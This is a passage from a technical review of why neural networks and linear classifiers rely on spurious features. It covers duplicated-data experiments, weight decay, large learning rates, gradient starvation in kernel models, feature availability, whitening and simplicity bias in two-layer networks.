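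For CIFAR-10 they made ten copies of each of 5,000 photographs and gave each copy a different coloured line pattern. Each pattern was assigned to one of the ten classes, but in this control set the pattern carried no information about the image's class. They then added 405,000 duplicates of the images whose pattern matched their class, so that these images outnumbered the others by about 9 to 1. A ResNet trained on the larger set was again less robust than one trained on the control set.

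The sets with duplicates also give a network more updates in each pass through the data. This probably doesn't explain the results, since in the linear theory more training reduces relative reliance on the background. It is harder to explain why the CIFAR-10 control network was not fully robust either, even though its data had neither skew. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect other causes specific to how neural networks learn.

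They also tested a linear classifier on the obesity data, with public transport as the spurious feature. The majority and minority groups had the same number of distinct examples, but duplicates raised the majority's share to 75% in one dataset and 85% in another. The weight on transport fell only slowly toward its final value near zero, over as many as 10,000 passes through the data and long after the classifier had fitted every example, and it fell more slowly in the dataset with the 85% majority. This is a closer test of the theorem than the network experiments, although the classifier was trained with logistic loss and random batches.

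### Balancing the groups and weight decay

Showing the classifier minority examples more often directly corrects statistical skew. If both groups have equal influence on the gradient, p is effectively 1/2 and w_sp stays at zero in the four-point model. Reweighting the loss has the same effect, but neither method removes geometric skew.

Nagarajan and colleagues also propose weight decay, which requires no group labels, and argue that it exponentially speeds up convergence to the max-margin solution. It appears to help less than that in the four-point example. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)(w_inv² + w_sp²) gives the loss a finite minimum, but the classifier at that minimum still uses the background. With p = 0.9, the ratio w_sp/w_inv is about 0.27 for λ = 0.01 and 0.14 for λ = 0.0001. Reducing the ratio to 0.01 would require a λ of about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁰, and ordinary gradient descent would take roughly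 1/λ units of training time to reach the minimum.

### Large learning rates

In the small-step model, raising the learning rate only increases how much t advances per step. With a learning rate 100 times as large, the classifier would reach t = 10⁵ instead of t = 10³ in the same number of steps, and the ratio of the weights would be 0.10 instead of 0.17. Experiments on networks have found much larger effects.

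Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained most of their networks at a constant learning rate until they fitted every training example. One of their datasets shows two handwritten digits side by side. The left digit determines the label, and the brighter right digit matches that label in 97.5% of training images. On test images where the right digit was uninformative, a ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 42% to 96% across learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1, and was generally higher at larger rates. On coloured digits, a ResNet-18's accuracy ranged from 68% to 92%, but a fully connected network's ranged only from 73% to 76%. A pretrained image transformer's worst-group accuracy on the celebrity faces ranged from 41% to 48%.

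Their explanation is that the network relies on the spurious feature early in training and misclassifies the minority. A large learning rate makes the outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in these mistakes. Suppose a batch has 90 majority examples with margin 1 and 10 minority examples with margin −1. Under logistic loss, the majority's total pull on the output is about 24 and the minority's is about 7. If the margins grow to 5 and −5, the majority's pull drops to 0.6 and the minority's rises to 9.9. The gradient now reduces the network's reliance on the spurious feature, as if the training set contained far more minority examples.

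Under exponential loss, small steps don't produce this reversal in the four-point model, because w_sp approaches the point where the two groups' gradients cancel but never passes it. A large step can overshoot that point, and the minority's gradient then pushes w_sp back down. A linear classifier would eventually return to that point anyway, so any lasting benefit of large steps in a network must come from changes in the features it learns.

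Some of the evidence supports this account. Across several datasets, test accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of a batch's loss that came from minority examples during training. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a network got nearly all the benefit of a large learning rate if the rate stayed high for the first 1,000 steps. Further training after the network had fitted the data hardly changed accuracy at either high or low rates.

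Puli and colleagues had suggested that large learning rates help by keeping margins more uniform, which should bring the average losses of the two groups closer together. Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite on two datasets. For the paired digits, the average majority loss was about 0.0095 times the minority loss at a low learning rate and 0.0000074 times at a high one.

Tuning other hyperparameters may help almost as much as tuning the learning rate. On coloured digits, tuning the batch size, momentum or weight penalty alone raised a ResNet-18's best accuracy to between 90% and 91%, compared with 92% for the learning rate. The proposed mechanism is also incomplete. Barsbey and colleagues prove that scaling up the outputs makes minority examples dominate the loss, but they have to assume that the invariant part of the network has already stabilised to show that the resulting gradient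 mainly changes the spurious part.

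## Feature strength and availability in kernel models

The theorems so far mostly concern linear classifiers, which take fixed features as input. A network computes features that change during training, so the theorems do not apply to it directly. They do apply to a very wide network, because its features hardly change.

### From a wide network to a linear model

Let f(x, θ) be the output of a network with parameters θ on an input x. If training moves the parameters only a short way from their starting values θ₀, the output is approximately

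f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + φ(x)·(θ − θ₀),

where φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters at θ₀. Each entry of φ(x) gives the effect on the output of a small change in one parameter.

In an ordinary network, φ(x) changes as the parameters move. In a very wide network, so many parameters contribute to the output that each needs to move only slightly to fit the data, so φ(x) stays nearly constant. It then acts as a fixed list of features, and the network is a linear model with one weight per feature.

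A gradient step on an example x′ adds a multiple of φ(x′) to the parameters. This changes the output on another input x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′),

which is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). A large value of K(x, x′) means that learning from x′ has a strong effect on the prediction for x. The architecture and the distribution of the starting weights determine K before training begins.

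Results about linear classifiers therefore hold for such a network, with φ(x) in place of x. The network usually has far more parameters than examples, so it behaves like an overparameterised linear model. However, unlike real networks, it never learns new features.

### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a feature's loss of learning signal when another feature already classifies the examples correctly. They studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Every example of one class contains a feature x₁, and a share π of them also contains x₂. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so the presence of either one identifies the class.

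Suppose training stops once the network assigns every example of this class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Under their assumptions, the margin on an input containing only x₂ is at most π log[(1 − δ)/δ]. With π = 0.1 and 1 − δ = 99.99%, the network gives such an input a probability of at most 72%.

Part of this gap arises because x₂ is rare. In a linear model with exponential loss, π = 0.1 and weights that start at zero, the margin on x₂ alone is 0.67 when the margin on x₁ alone reaches 9.2. The margin on x₂ would have been 7.0 at that point if the examples with x₂ had not also contained x₁. Most of the gap therefore comes from starvation, meaning that x₁ has already reduced the loss on the examples that could have increased the weight on x₂. The max-margin classifier gives x₂ no weight because the examples with only x₁ already force the weight on x₁ to be at least 1.

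Tachet des Combes and colleagues trained a network on photographs of dogs, which they brightened, and cats, which they darkened. The network classified every modified test image correctly but only 43.2% of the unmodified ones. Brightness agreed with the label in every training image, so there was no minority group on which relying on it would cause errors. Tachet des Combes and colleagues attribute the result to the frequency of the brightness feature, but brightness also affects every pixel, so its strength could equally be responsible.

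### Strength as a singular value

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a version of the theory for the NTK in which strength plays the main role. Multiply each vector φ(x_i) by its label, stack the results as the rows of a matrix, and take the singular value decomposition USVᵀ. This splits the data into perpendicular directions, the columns of V. Each direction counts as a feature, and its singular value s_j, which measures how far the data extend along it, is the feature's strength. The entry U_ij is the weight of feature j in example i. If m_i is the margin of example i, the network's response to feature j is

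z_j = Σ_i U_ij m_i.

Features in this sense need not match anything a person would name. In the four-point dataset with B = 1, they are "shape plus background" and "shape minus background", with squared strengths of 2pn and 2(1 − p)n for n examples. The majority group contains only the first feature, and the minority group contains only the second.

The analysis adds weight decay, in the form of a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², to the summed logistic loss. Let α_i = 1/(1 + e^(m_i)), the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label on example i. This is also the strength of that example's pull on the parameters. Setting the gradient of the penalised loss to zero shows that the best parameters are a sum of the labelled examples, weighted by their pulls:

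θ = (1/λ) Σ_i α_i y_i φ(x_i).

Pezeshki and colleagues then treat the α_i themselves as the unknowns, which is called the dual problem. Gradient ascent on it gives

dα_i/dt = η [ log((1 − α_i)/α_i) − (1/λ) Σ_j M_ij α_j ], with M = US²Uᵀ.

Here η is the learning rate, and M_ij is the kernel between examples i and j multiplied by both labels. The logarithm is the margin corresponding to α_i, and the sum is the margin that all the pulls produce. α_i settles when the two margins are equal.

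The matrix M couples the examples. If M_ij is positive, the pull of example j raises the margin of example i, which lowers α_i. Example i then contributes less to learning any other feature it contains.

Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

where z₂* is the response to feature 2 at the optimum. In words, strengthening feature 1 reduces the network's final response to feature 2. The theorem covers two examples and two features, with

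U = [ √(1 − δ²), −δ ; δ, √(1 − δ²) ].

The second example consists mostly of feature 2 but contains an amount δ of feature 1. If δ is small and positive and s₁ > s₂, feature 1 starves feature 2.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the effect with stronger coupling, setting δ = 0.6 and s₂ = 2. With λ = 1, raising s₁ from 2 to 6 increases the response to feature 1 from 1.46 to 3.62 and reduces the response to feature 2 from 0.21 to 0.16.

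The proof keeps only first-order terms in δ and replaces log(1 − α) with −α, which is accurate when the network already fits the examples well. The result is also about the end of training, despite the name "gradient starvation". The dual equation does not describe the path gradient descent takes through the weights, and is guaranteed to agree with gradient descent only on the final solution.

The sign of δ matters more to the original puzzle than these approximations do. The derivative is proportional to δ, so a negative δ reverses the effect. The strong feature then favors the wrong label for the second example, as the background does for a cow on sand. The example keeps a high loss, and its contribution to learning feature 2 grows. Starvation therefore describes datasets like the brightened dogs, where the spurious feature is never wrong, better than datasets with a minority group. In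 the four-point dataset with B = 1, the two groups are not coupled, so the slower growth of the invariant weight is starvation only in the informal sense.

### Penalising the outputs

To remove the coupling, Pezeshki and colleagues replace the penalty on the weights with one on the outputs, (λ/2) Σ f(x_i)². This is spectral decoupling, one of the losses that Puli and colleagues later tested. In the dual equation, US²Uᵀ becomes US²S⁻²Uᵀ. If the network has enough parameters to produce any set of training outputs, this is the identity matrix, and

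dα_i/dt = η [ log((1 − α_i)/α_i) − α_i/λ ].

Each example now follows its own equation, and all of them reach the same margin m, which solves λm = 1/(1 + e^m) and is about 3.4 for λ = 0.01. Strengthening one feature no longer lowers the response to another. Intuitively, the penalty discourages greater confidence on examples that the network already fits, so learning a new feature becomes a better way to fit the rest.

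Equal margins on the training data don't determine a model's outputs on new inputs. Many parameter vectors produce the same training outputs, and gradient descent converges to the one closest to its starting point, which relies more on strong features than on weak ones.

The experiments used ordinary networks outside the NTK regime. On CIFAR-10 images slightly altered to cause errors, the penalty raised accuracy from 30.1% to 67.7% without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. On Colored MNIST, it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. Invariant risk minimisation, which requires a label for each example's environment, reached 67.1%.

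The penalised network had still learned the colours. On blank coloured images, where colour was the only clue and usually pointed to the wrong label, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. But it was much less confident in those predictions, so the digit's shape could override the colour when both were present.

The theory does not fully account for this success. Colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, and following colour alone would give 85% accuracy on the pooled data. The penalised network's training accuracy was 70.0%, so it usually followed shape. It therefore favoured the less predictive feature, whereas decoupling should only stop one feature from suppressing another. Tuning may explain the difference, since Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that they used the test environment to choose the settings for every method.

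On the celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version of the penalty pulled the outputs toward a target value for each class, and its four settings were chosen to give the best worst-group performance. Some of the gain may depend on tuning the settings this way, since Puli and colleagues' margin-control losses did worse on the faces when tuned without group labels.

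### Predictivity and availability

A singular value grows with a feature's scale and with how often the feature agrees with the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) object that this notion of strength mixes two properties. They define predictivity as how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability as how easily a model can extract it from the input.

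Their synthetic data make it possible to vary the two separately. Given the label y, two hidden values z_sp and z_inv are normally distributed around yμ_sp and yμ_inv, each with variance 1 and usually with a correlation of 0.6. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label, which is 90% for μ = 1.28 and 85% for μ = 1.04. The classifier receives

x = a_sp u_sp z_sp + a_inv u_inv z_inv,

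where u_sp and u_inv are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. The numbers a_sp and a_inv are the amplifications. Increasing one makes that feature more available without changing how much information it carries. Hermann and colleagues also vary "nesting", in which a feature passes through several random nonlinear layers before it reaches the classifier.

Unlike in the original puzzle, the invariant feature here is only 90% predictive, so the best classifier uses both features. When the spurious feature is 85% predictive, the best classifier gives the invariant feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the spurious one. The question is whether a network relies on the spurious feature more than the best classifier does.

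Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias relative to the best classifier. They evaluate a model on a grid of 900 combinations of z_sp and z_inv and measure how closely its decisions follow the sign of each feature. The model's reliance score is the measure for the spurious feature minus the measure for the invariant one, and it runs from −1 (only the invariant feature matters) to +1 (only the spurious one does). Shortcut bias is this score minus that of linear discriminant analysis, which finds the optimal linear boundary for Gaussian classes.

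The networks were trained on 3,200 examples with squared loss. When both features were 90% predictive, an eight-layer ReLU network relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification of the spurious feature, it relied more on that feature than on the invariant one, even though the spurious feature was less predictive. One such network had a bias of 0.53. Bias increased with depth. Networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than networks of the same shape with linear units, which showed little bias. Networks also relied more on a lightly nested feature than on a deeply nested one.

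A similar effect appeared in images containing a circle and a square, whose colours encoded the two features. A ResNet-18 preferred the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. On Waterbirds, making the bird larger, removing patches of background or turning the background grey all increased accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background. This is good evidence that a background's area and colour affect how much a network uses it, because these changes didn't affect how often the background agreed with the label.

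### What the kernel theorems establish

Hermann and colleagues also offer a theoretical account using the NTK of a two-layer network. They study the kernel operator, which averages a function over the whole data distribution, weighting each point by its similarity to the input:

(Tf)(x) = ∫ K(x, x′) f(x′) p(x′) dx′.

An eigenfunction is a function that this operator only rescales. The learned predictor is a combination of the eigenfunctions with nonzero scale factors.

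To find the kernel's eigenfunctions, the proofs shrink each Gaussian class to a point at its mean, where feature i has size v_i = a_i μ_i. A linear network's kernel then has one eigenfunction, proportional to v·x. For a ReLU network, the proofs replace the kernel with a quadratic approximation, which has two eigenfunctions. One is again proportional to v·x, and the other takes the same value at x and −x.

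The measure of bias is how much the predictor changes when a feature's amplification changes. To compute it, one multiplies a₁ by b₁ and a₂ by b₂, keeps the same eigenfunctions, and recomputes their coefficients. The alignment γ is the normalised product of the old and new predictors, averaged over the data, and equals 1 when the two are proportional. The sensitivity ζ_i is a derivative of γ with respect to b_i, evaluated at b₁ = b₂ = 1.

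Theorem 3 proves that, for a linear network, |ζ₁| − |ζ₂| is zero for derivatives of every order. Theorem 4 proves that, for the approximate ReLU kernel, the difference is zero up to the eighth derivative, but at the ninth it is

|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = 5670 (v₁v₂)⁸ (v₁² − v₂²) / (v₁² + v₂²)⁹.

If the features are equally predictive, the more amplified one has the larger ninth derivative, which Hermann and colleagues interpret as a bias toward it. The bias can also be toward a less predictive feature if it is amplified enough. With predictivities of 85% and 90%, the less predictive feature must be amplified more than about 1.24 times as much as the other.

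The ninth derivative appears because the alignment is extremely flat. For the approximate ReLU kernel it simplifies to

γ = 1/√(1 + tan⁸(θ/2)),

where θ is the angle between the vector (v₁, v₂) before and after the change. The alignment therefore falls only with the eighth power of a small change. To leading order, the angle is the same whichever feature changes, so the difference shows up one order later.

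The effect is tiny. With two equally predictive features whose amplifications are 2 and 1, doubling the more amplified feature reduces γ by about one part in 100 million. Doubling the other reduces γ by about 23 times as much, although greater sensitivity to the available feature would suggest the opposite. Halving the features reverses the order. The ninth derivative therefore measures a small asymmetry between increases and decreases, and it cannot explain a shortcut bias as large as 0.53.

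Theorem 4 also depends on coding the two classes as 1 and 0. The second eigenfunction has the same value at the centres of both classes, so it can't help distinguish them. It enters the predictor only to fit the average label of one half. With labels of +1 and −1, its coefficient would be zero, the predictor would contain only the linear eigenfunction, and the measure would show no bias in the ReLU network either.

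Theorem 3 has a different weakness. With only one eigenfunction, any change in amplification just multiplies the predictor by a constant, so γ cannot be used to detect a bias. But by any ordinary standard, this linear model is biased toward the available feature. It weights each hidden value z_i in proportion to a_i²μ_i, so if the features are equally predictive and one has twice the amplification, that one gets four times the weight.

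Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by fitting the exact ReLU kernel to 50 simulated examples, and the direction of the bias matched the theory. But the standard deviation within each class was 0.01, compared with 1 in their main experiments, so the check did not test the approximation that shrinks each class to a point. Their experiments are much stronger evidence for availability bias than their theorems are.

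### Are linear models biased?

Linear networks show little bias, whereas the linear classifiers in the earlier sections repeatedly relied on spurious features. This apparent contradiction arises because the data determine different things in the two cases.

With more examples than features, ordinary least squares usually has one solution, and its predictions do not depend on how the features are scaled. If we multiply the spurious coordinate by c, its weight is divided by c. In the main experiments of Hermann and colleagues, all the inputs lie in a plane spanned by two directions, and 3,200 examples are plenty to determine two weights. A linear network trained for long enough on squared loss should therefore approach the optimal classifier however much each feature is amplified. The theorems do not capture this because they shrink each class to a point, which removes the variation that determines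 the second weight.

A feature's scale matters when training favors small weights, which happens if there are fewer examples than features, if the weights are penalized, or if the data are separable and the loss is logistic. A feature with c times the scale needs only 1/c of the weight to have the same effect on the output, so it contributes only 1/c² as much to the squared norm. This is why the large scale of the background matters in Puli and colleagues' perception task.

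A feature's scale can also matter when training is short. Under squared loss, gradient descent learns an isolated feature at a rate proportional to the square of its scale. At an amplification ratio of 64, the largest that Hermann and colleagues mention for their depth experiment, it would learn the less available feature roughly 4,000 times more slowly.

Hermann and colleagues also use a different benchmark. They count only reliance on the spurious feature beyond that of the optimal classifier, which itself uses the feature. In the original puzzle, the optimal classifier gives the spurious feature no weight, so any reliance counts.

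A wide ReLU network belongs with the biased linear models because it is linear in φ(x) but has more parameters than examples. The data therefore leave many of its weights undetermined, and the preference for small changes determines them. This probably explains much of the bias that nonlinear networks, but not linear ones, show when trained on the same 3,200 examples. If so, the bias should shrink as the training set grows, which Hermann and colleagues did not test. They did find that a pretrained ResNet-50 was sensitive to changes in the background when they trained only its last layer. That layer is a linear model, so linearity alone does not prevent this sensitivity in a classifier whose inputs come from a network.

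### Whitening as a test of scale

If a preference for large-scale features causes the reliance, then putting all directions on the same scale should reduce it. Holstege and colleagues tested this by whitening the inputs of linear classifiers. Let ν_k be the variance of the data along the k-th principal direction, and let v_k be the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. The squared norm that the max-margin classifier minimises is

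Σ_k v_k²/ν_k.

A direction with 100 times the variance therefore costs one hundredth as much to use. Whitening sets every ν_k to 1.

Their main theorem applies this to the noise model of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, with ψ > 1 times as many noise dimensions as examples. As the numbers of dimensions and examples grow, the weights on the invariant and spurious features approach the values that least squares would give with unlimited data. Whitening therefore undoes the effect of the norm and recovers the kind of classifier Hermann and colleagues use as a benchmark. For example, if both features have a standard deviation of 0.1 around their central values and the background agrees with the label 90% of the time, the invariant feature contributes about 0.97 to the margin and the spurious feature about 0.02, whatever the spurious feature's original scale.

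In this example, the noise dimensions add a random error to each prediction, with a variance of about 0.01/(ψ − 1). With twice as many noise dimensions as examples, the standard deviation is 0.1, which is harmless. With 1% more noise dimensions than examples, it is about 1, as large as the signal. Whitening scales up directions in which the sample happens to vary little, and the classifier then uses them to memorise the examples. Holstege and colleagues observed this failure in simulations and reduced it by correcting the variance estimates for sampling error.

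They also show that, for a linear model on centred data, spectral decoupling, which penalises the model's outputs, is the same as whitening the inputs and then fitting a logistic regression with an ordinary penalty on the weights.

On real data, they fine-tuned pretrained networks, extracted the final-layer features and fitted a logistic regression to them with balanced classes. Whitening the features raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points and also improved it on the celebrity faces. On Waterbirds, scaling each coordinate separately to unit variance, which preserves the correlations between coordinates, gave worst-group accuracy 23.6 points lower than whitening and about 10 points lower than leaving the features unchanged. The scale that matters on Waterbirds therefore seems to be that of directions combining many coordinates.

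In the third dataset, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is the presence of a negation word, which is common in contradictions. Whitening shifted the classifier toward directions with less variance, as intended, but did not significantly change worst-group accuracy, so a preference for large-scale directions was probably not the main cause of the classifier's errors. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a "simple" feature in their sense, and that a classifier may need it for the task.

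Whitening also added little where another method had already reduced the reliance on high-variance directions. When Holstege and colleagues retrained the last layer on group-balanced data, whitening further improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the faces or the sentences. All these tests rescale features that a network has already learned, so they cannot show why training gave the background a large scale.

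## Simplicity bias in two-layer networks

In the kernel models, a network's features stay fixed during training. When a network starts from small weights, however, its hidden units turn toward particular directions in the data as it learns. Several theorems about two-layer networks characterize these directions. Most of them imply that the network ends up depending on the simplest feature that fits, but the definition of "simple" varies between theorems.

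### What counts as simple

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) count the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using one feature alone. If a single threshold on the feature separates the classes, the boundary needs one piece. In a "k-slab" feature, positive and negative examples alternate across k stretches of a line, so the boundary needs k − 1 pieces.

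In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) use features that are functions of ±1 bits, and vary a feature's complexity by changing the degree of the polynomial that expresses it. For example, the XOR of two bits is x₁x₂, which has degree 2. Another definition calls a feature simple if a linear classifier can predict it from the hidden units of an untrained network. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) attributes this second definition to Hermann and Lampinen, and finds no consensus among these two definitions and several others.

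Which of two features is simpler can depend on the definition. The majority vote of three bits equals (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, which has degree 3, so the XOR of two bits is simpler by degree. But the vote is simpler by linear pieces, because the single plane x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0 separates its two outcomes, while no single line separates those of XOR. The vote should also be simpler by linear decodability, since each bit is correlated with the vote but neither bit is correlated with XOR.

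Degree also doesn't reliably predict how fast a network learns. The parity of d bits is the product of all of them, and Qiu and colleagues note that the time to learn it grows exponentially with d. For a staircase function, which depends on the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d, the time grows only polynomially, because a network can learn x₁ first and build each longer term on the one before. They therefore use learning time as the measure of complexity. This measure can rank features, but it can't explain why a network learns one sooner than another. Counting linear pieces avoids that circularity, but it doesn't account for a feature's scale, which is part of what Hermann and colleagues call availability.

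### One linear coordinate and one slab

Shah and colleagues prove their theorem for data with d coordinates. The first is linear, with x₁ = y. The second is a 3-slab, where x₂ is 0 when y = −1 and is +1 or −1 at random when y = +1. Either coordinate alone is enough to classify every example. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are standard normal noise.

The network has k hidden ReLU units and computes

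f(x) = Σ v_j max(0, w_j·x),

where each output weight v_j is fixed at +1/√k or −1/√k. Training changes only the weights w_j, which start very small, and uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). With at least on the order of d² examples, and d large enough relative to k, the following holds with high probability after a constant number of steps:

|w_linear| ≈ 2/√k and |w_slab| = O(1/√(dk log d)).

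The slab weight is smaller by a factor of about √(d log d) and has barely changed from its starting value. The network still classifies almost all new examples correctly.

The slab goes unlearned because its gradients cancel. While every margin is below 1, each example has the same influence, and a step of size η changes w_j by

η v_j × the average of y x,

counting only the examples on which unit j is active and treating the rest as zero. On the linear coordinate, yx₁ = y² = 1 for every example, so all the active examples push the same way. About half of them are active at the start, and the weight grows by ηv_j/2.

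On the slab coordinate, yx₂ is zero for negative examples. For positive examples it is +1 as often as −1. What remains after these cancel is

(ηv_j/4) × [P(active when x₂ = 1) − P(active when x₂ = −1)],

where both probabilities are for positive examples. At the start, the slab weight is only about 1/√d as large as the combined noise weights, so it barely affects whether the unit is active, and this difference is of order 1/√d. After a step or so, the linear weight mostly decides when the unit is active. The unit then responds alike to both sides of the slab, and the remaining push nearly vanishes.

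After t steps, the linear weight reaches tηv_j/2 and the margins reach tη/4. At t = 4/η, the margins are about 1 and the linear weights are about 2/√k in size. The hinge loss is then close to zero, so little gradient remains for learning the slab.

The constants in the proof are so large that, with a step size of 1, the proof requires more than 10^5,000 dimensions. The cancellation doesn't depend on those constants, and the experiments show the same behaviour in 50 dimensions.

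### The randomisation test

To find out which features a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues replace a feature's value in each test example with its value in another example drawn at random. The feature then carries no information about the label. Performance falls to chance if the network depends on the feature and stays the same if the network ignores it. They measure performance by AUC, which is 1 when the outputs rank every positive example above every negative one and 0.5 when the ranking is no better than chance.

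The test used two synthetic datasets with 50 coordinates, and images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Images in one class show a 0 above a car, and images in the other show a 1 above a truck.

| Simple feature | Complex features | AUC, simple feature randomised | AUC, complex features randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear coordinate | 49 five-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One five-slab | 49 seven-slabs | 0.49 | 1.00 |
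| Digit | Vehicle | 0.50–0.53 | 1.00 |

The synthetic results come from a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, and the image results come from four standard image networks. Using 249 slabs instead of 49 made no difference. The networks could learn the complex features. Without the linear coordinate, they classified perfectly from the slabs, and one image network reached 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles alone.

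In these datasets the simple feature is never wrong, so there is no minority group. In a further experiment closer to the original puzzle, Shah and colleagues made the linear coordinate uninformative for 10% of examples, which limited a linear classifier to 95% accuracy. They also added 49 seven-slabs that each predicted the label perfectly. Six networks, each with the best of 180 combinations of training settings, scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data. Randomising all the slabs left accuracy at about 94.5%, while randomising the linear coordinate reduced it to 50%. The networks were 98.4% to 99.9% accurate on the training data, so they had fitted most of the examples where the linear coordinate fails, presumably by memorising them, since they ignored the slabs.

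A network's initial weights also affect which features it uses. Shah and colleagues first trained a network to use slabs, then trained it further on data with a linear coordinate, and it still relied partly on the slabs. This is consistent with the early-gradient explanation, in which a network relies less on a feature because another one fits the data first.

The hidden units may still carry some information about a feature that the output ignores. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of the paired images. They fitted a new linear classifier to its last-layer features, using images whose digit and photograph no longer matched. The new classifier identified the photograph's class with up to about 45% accuracy, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone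 and 10% for guessing. With light regularisation, the classifier's accuracy fell by about 8 points between epochs 64 and 256, so the network seems to have lost some of the information late in training.

### Simplicity from margin maximisation

The theorem of Shah and colleagues covers only the first few steps of training. Other theorems describe the limit of training, using the result that gradient descent on the logistic loss increases the margin. Most of these assume gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

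Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, study networks of m units with Leaky ReLU activation, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant α between 0 and 1. Multiplying all the parameters θ by c multiplies the output by c², so they define the normalised margin as

min over examples of y f(x)/‖θ‖².

Their data are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that whenever x appears in the training set, −x appears with the opposite label. For such data, they prove that every network with the largest possible normalised margin is linear. If w* is the max-margin linear classifier scaled to unit length, then a network with ‖θ‖ = 1 computes

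f(x) = ((1 + α)/4) w*·x.

The proof pairs each hidden unit with a copy that has the signs of all its weights reversed, and scales both to keep the total norm the same. On symmetric data, this never reduces the margin. It also makes the network linear, because φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + α)z, where φ is the activation.

A second theorem shows that, under some regularity conditions, gradient flow from small enough random weights reaches this solution with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)), which is 99.8% for ten units. Early in training, every example has the same influence, and each unit turns toward the average of y x over the training set or directly away from it. For the four points (±1, ±B), this average is (1, (2p − 1)B), the same direction as a linear classifier's first gradient step. The network then behaves as if it had only two units, which eventually align with the max-margin direction.

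These theorems show that geometric skew also occurs in a nonlinear network. The earlier dataset with two points per class is symmetric, so a two-layer network trained on it from small weights converges to a classifier in the direction (1/3, 1/3) and misclassifies the cow at (1, −2). Both features in that dataset are linear. Simplicity bias makes the boundary straight, and the margin determines how much weight the background gets.

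When the data lack symmetry, training from small weights can produce a simple solution even where margin maximisation would favour a more complicated one. Lyu and colleagues show that adding three suitably chosen points to any linearly separable dataset leads gradient flow to a linear boundary, even though a curved one would have a larger normalised margin. One point lies far out along w*, where it dominates the early gradients. The other two share a label and lie close to the boundary, on either side of the w* axis.

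*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) does not need symmetry. It assumes that the input coordinates are independent given the label. On one of them, the linear coordinate, positive examples lie at γ or above and negative examples at −γ or below. The others resemble slabs, where the possible values include 0 for negative examples and both +1 and −1 for positive ones. At least one slab separates the classes perfectly. The paper proves that if γ ≥ 1 and gradient flow converges, then under some technical conditions an infinitely wide ReLU network that learns its features ends up depending only on the linear coordinate, however many slabs there are.

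The reason is again a cancellation. In the simplest version, the linear coordinate is γy and each slab coordinate is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1 at random for positive ones. If a hidden unit is active on all the positive examples, giving it a slab weight raises its output on one side of the slab and lowers it equally on the other, so the average margin stays the same but the norm increases. A larger slab weight could change the average by switching the unit off for some positive examples, but the same norm would raise the margin more if used for the linear coordinate and the bias. The final network has one type of unit active only on positive examples and another active only on negative ones, and this arrangement requires γ ≥ 1.

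That condition also limits what the theorem shows, because it makes the gap between the classes at least 2 on the linear coordinate, while the gap on a slab is at most 1. The linear feature therefore has an advantage in scale as well as in simplicity. A companion theorem for the NTK regime requires γ ≥ 7.

Morwani and colleagues then define simplicity bias as dependence on a few directions in the input when the remaining directions could also predict the label. They trained a small network on 2,048 features from a pretrained ResNet-50 and looked for such directions. On Waterbirds, keeping an image's values along three directions and taking the rest from another image gave 91.5% accuracy, compared with 91.9% on unmodified features. A second network trained without the three directions was still highly accurate. This is good evidence of low-dimensional dependence in a more realistic setting,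 but the three directions might describe the bird, the background or both.

Tsoy and Konstantinov do not assume that the data are linearly separable. They prove, for nearly arbitrary data and small starting weights, that the units with non-negligible weights cluster around a few directions early in training, and that these directions depend on the data but not on the network's width. XOR-like data produce four directions, one for each cluster of examples. They also show that the network keeps only these four directions in the limit of infinite training, provided that a four-unit network converges as expected, an assumption they support with simulations and a partial proof. Simplicity here means few distinct hidden units, and the decision boundary is not straight. The theorem does not determine whether the surviving directions belong to spurious or invariant features.

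### Two meanings of margin

Shah et al. argue that simplicity bias reduces the margin. A classifier that combines the linear coordinate with all the slabs would keep its boundary far from every example, and they expected a large-margin network to use both kinds of feature. Lyu et al. and Morwani et al. instead derive simplicity from margin maximisation. The two positions are compatible because they use different measures of margin.

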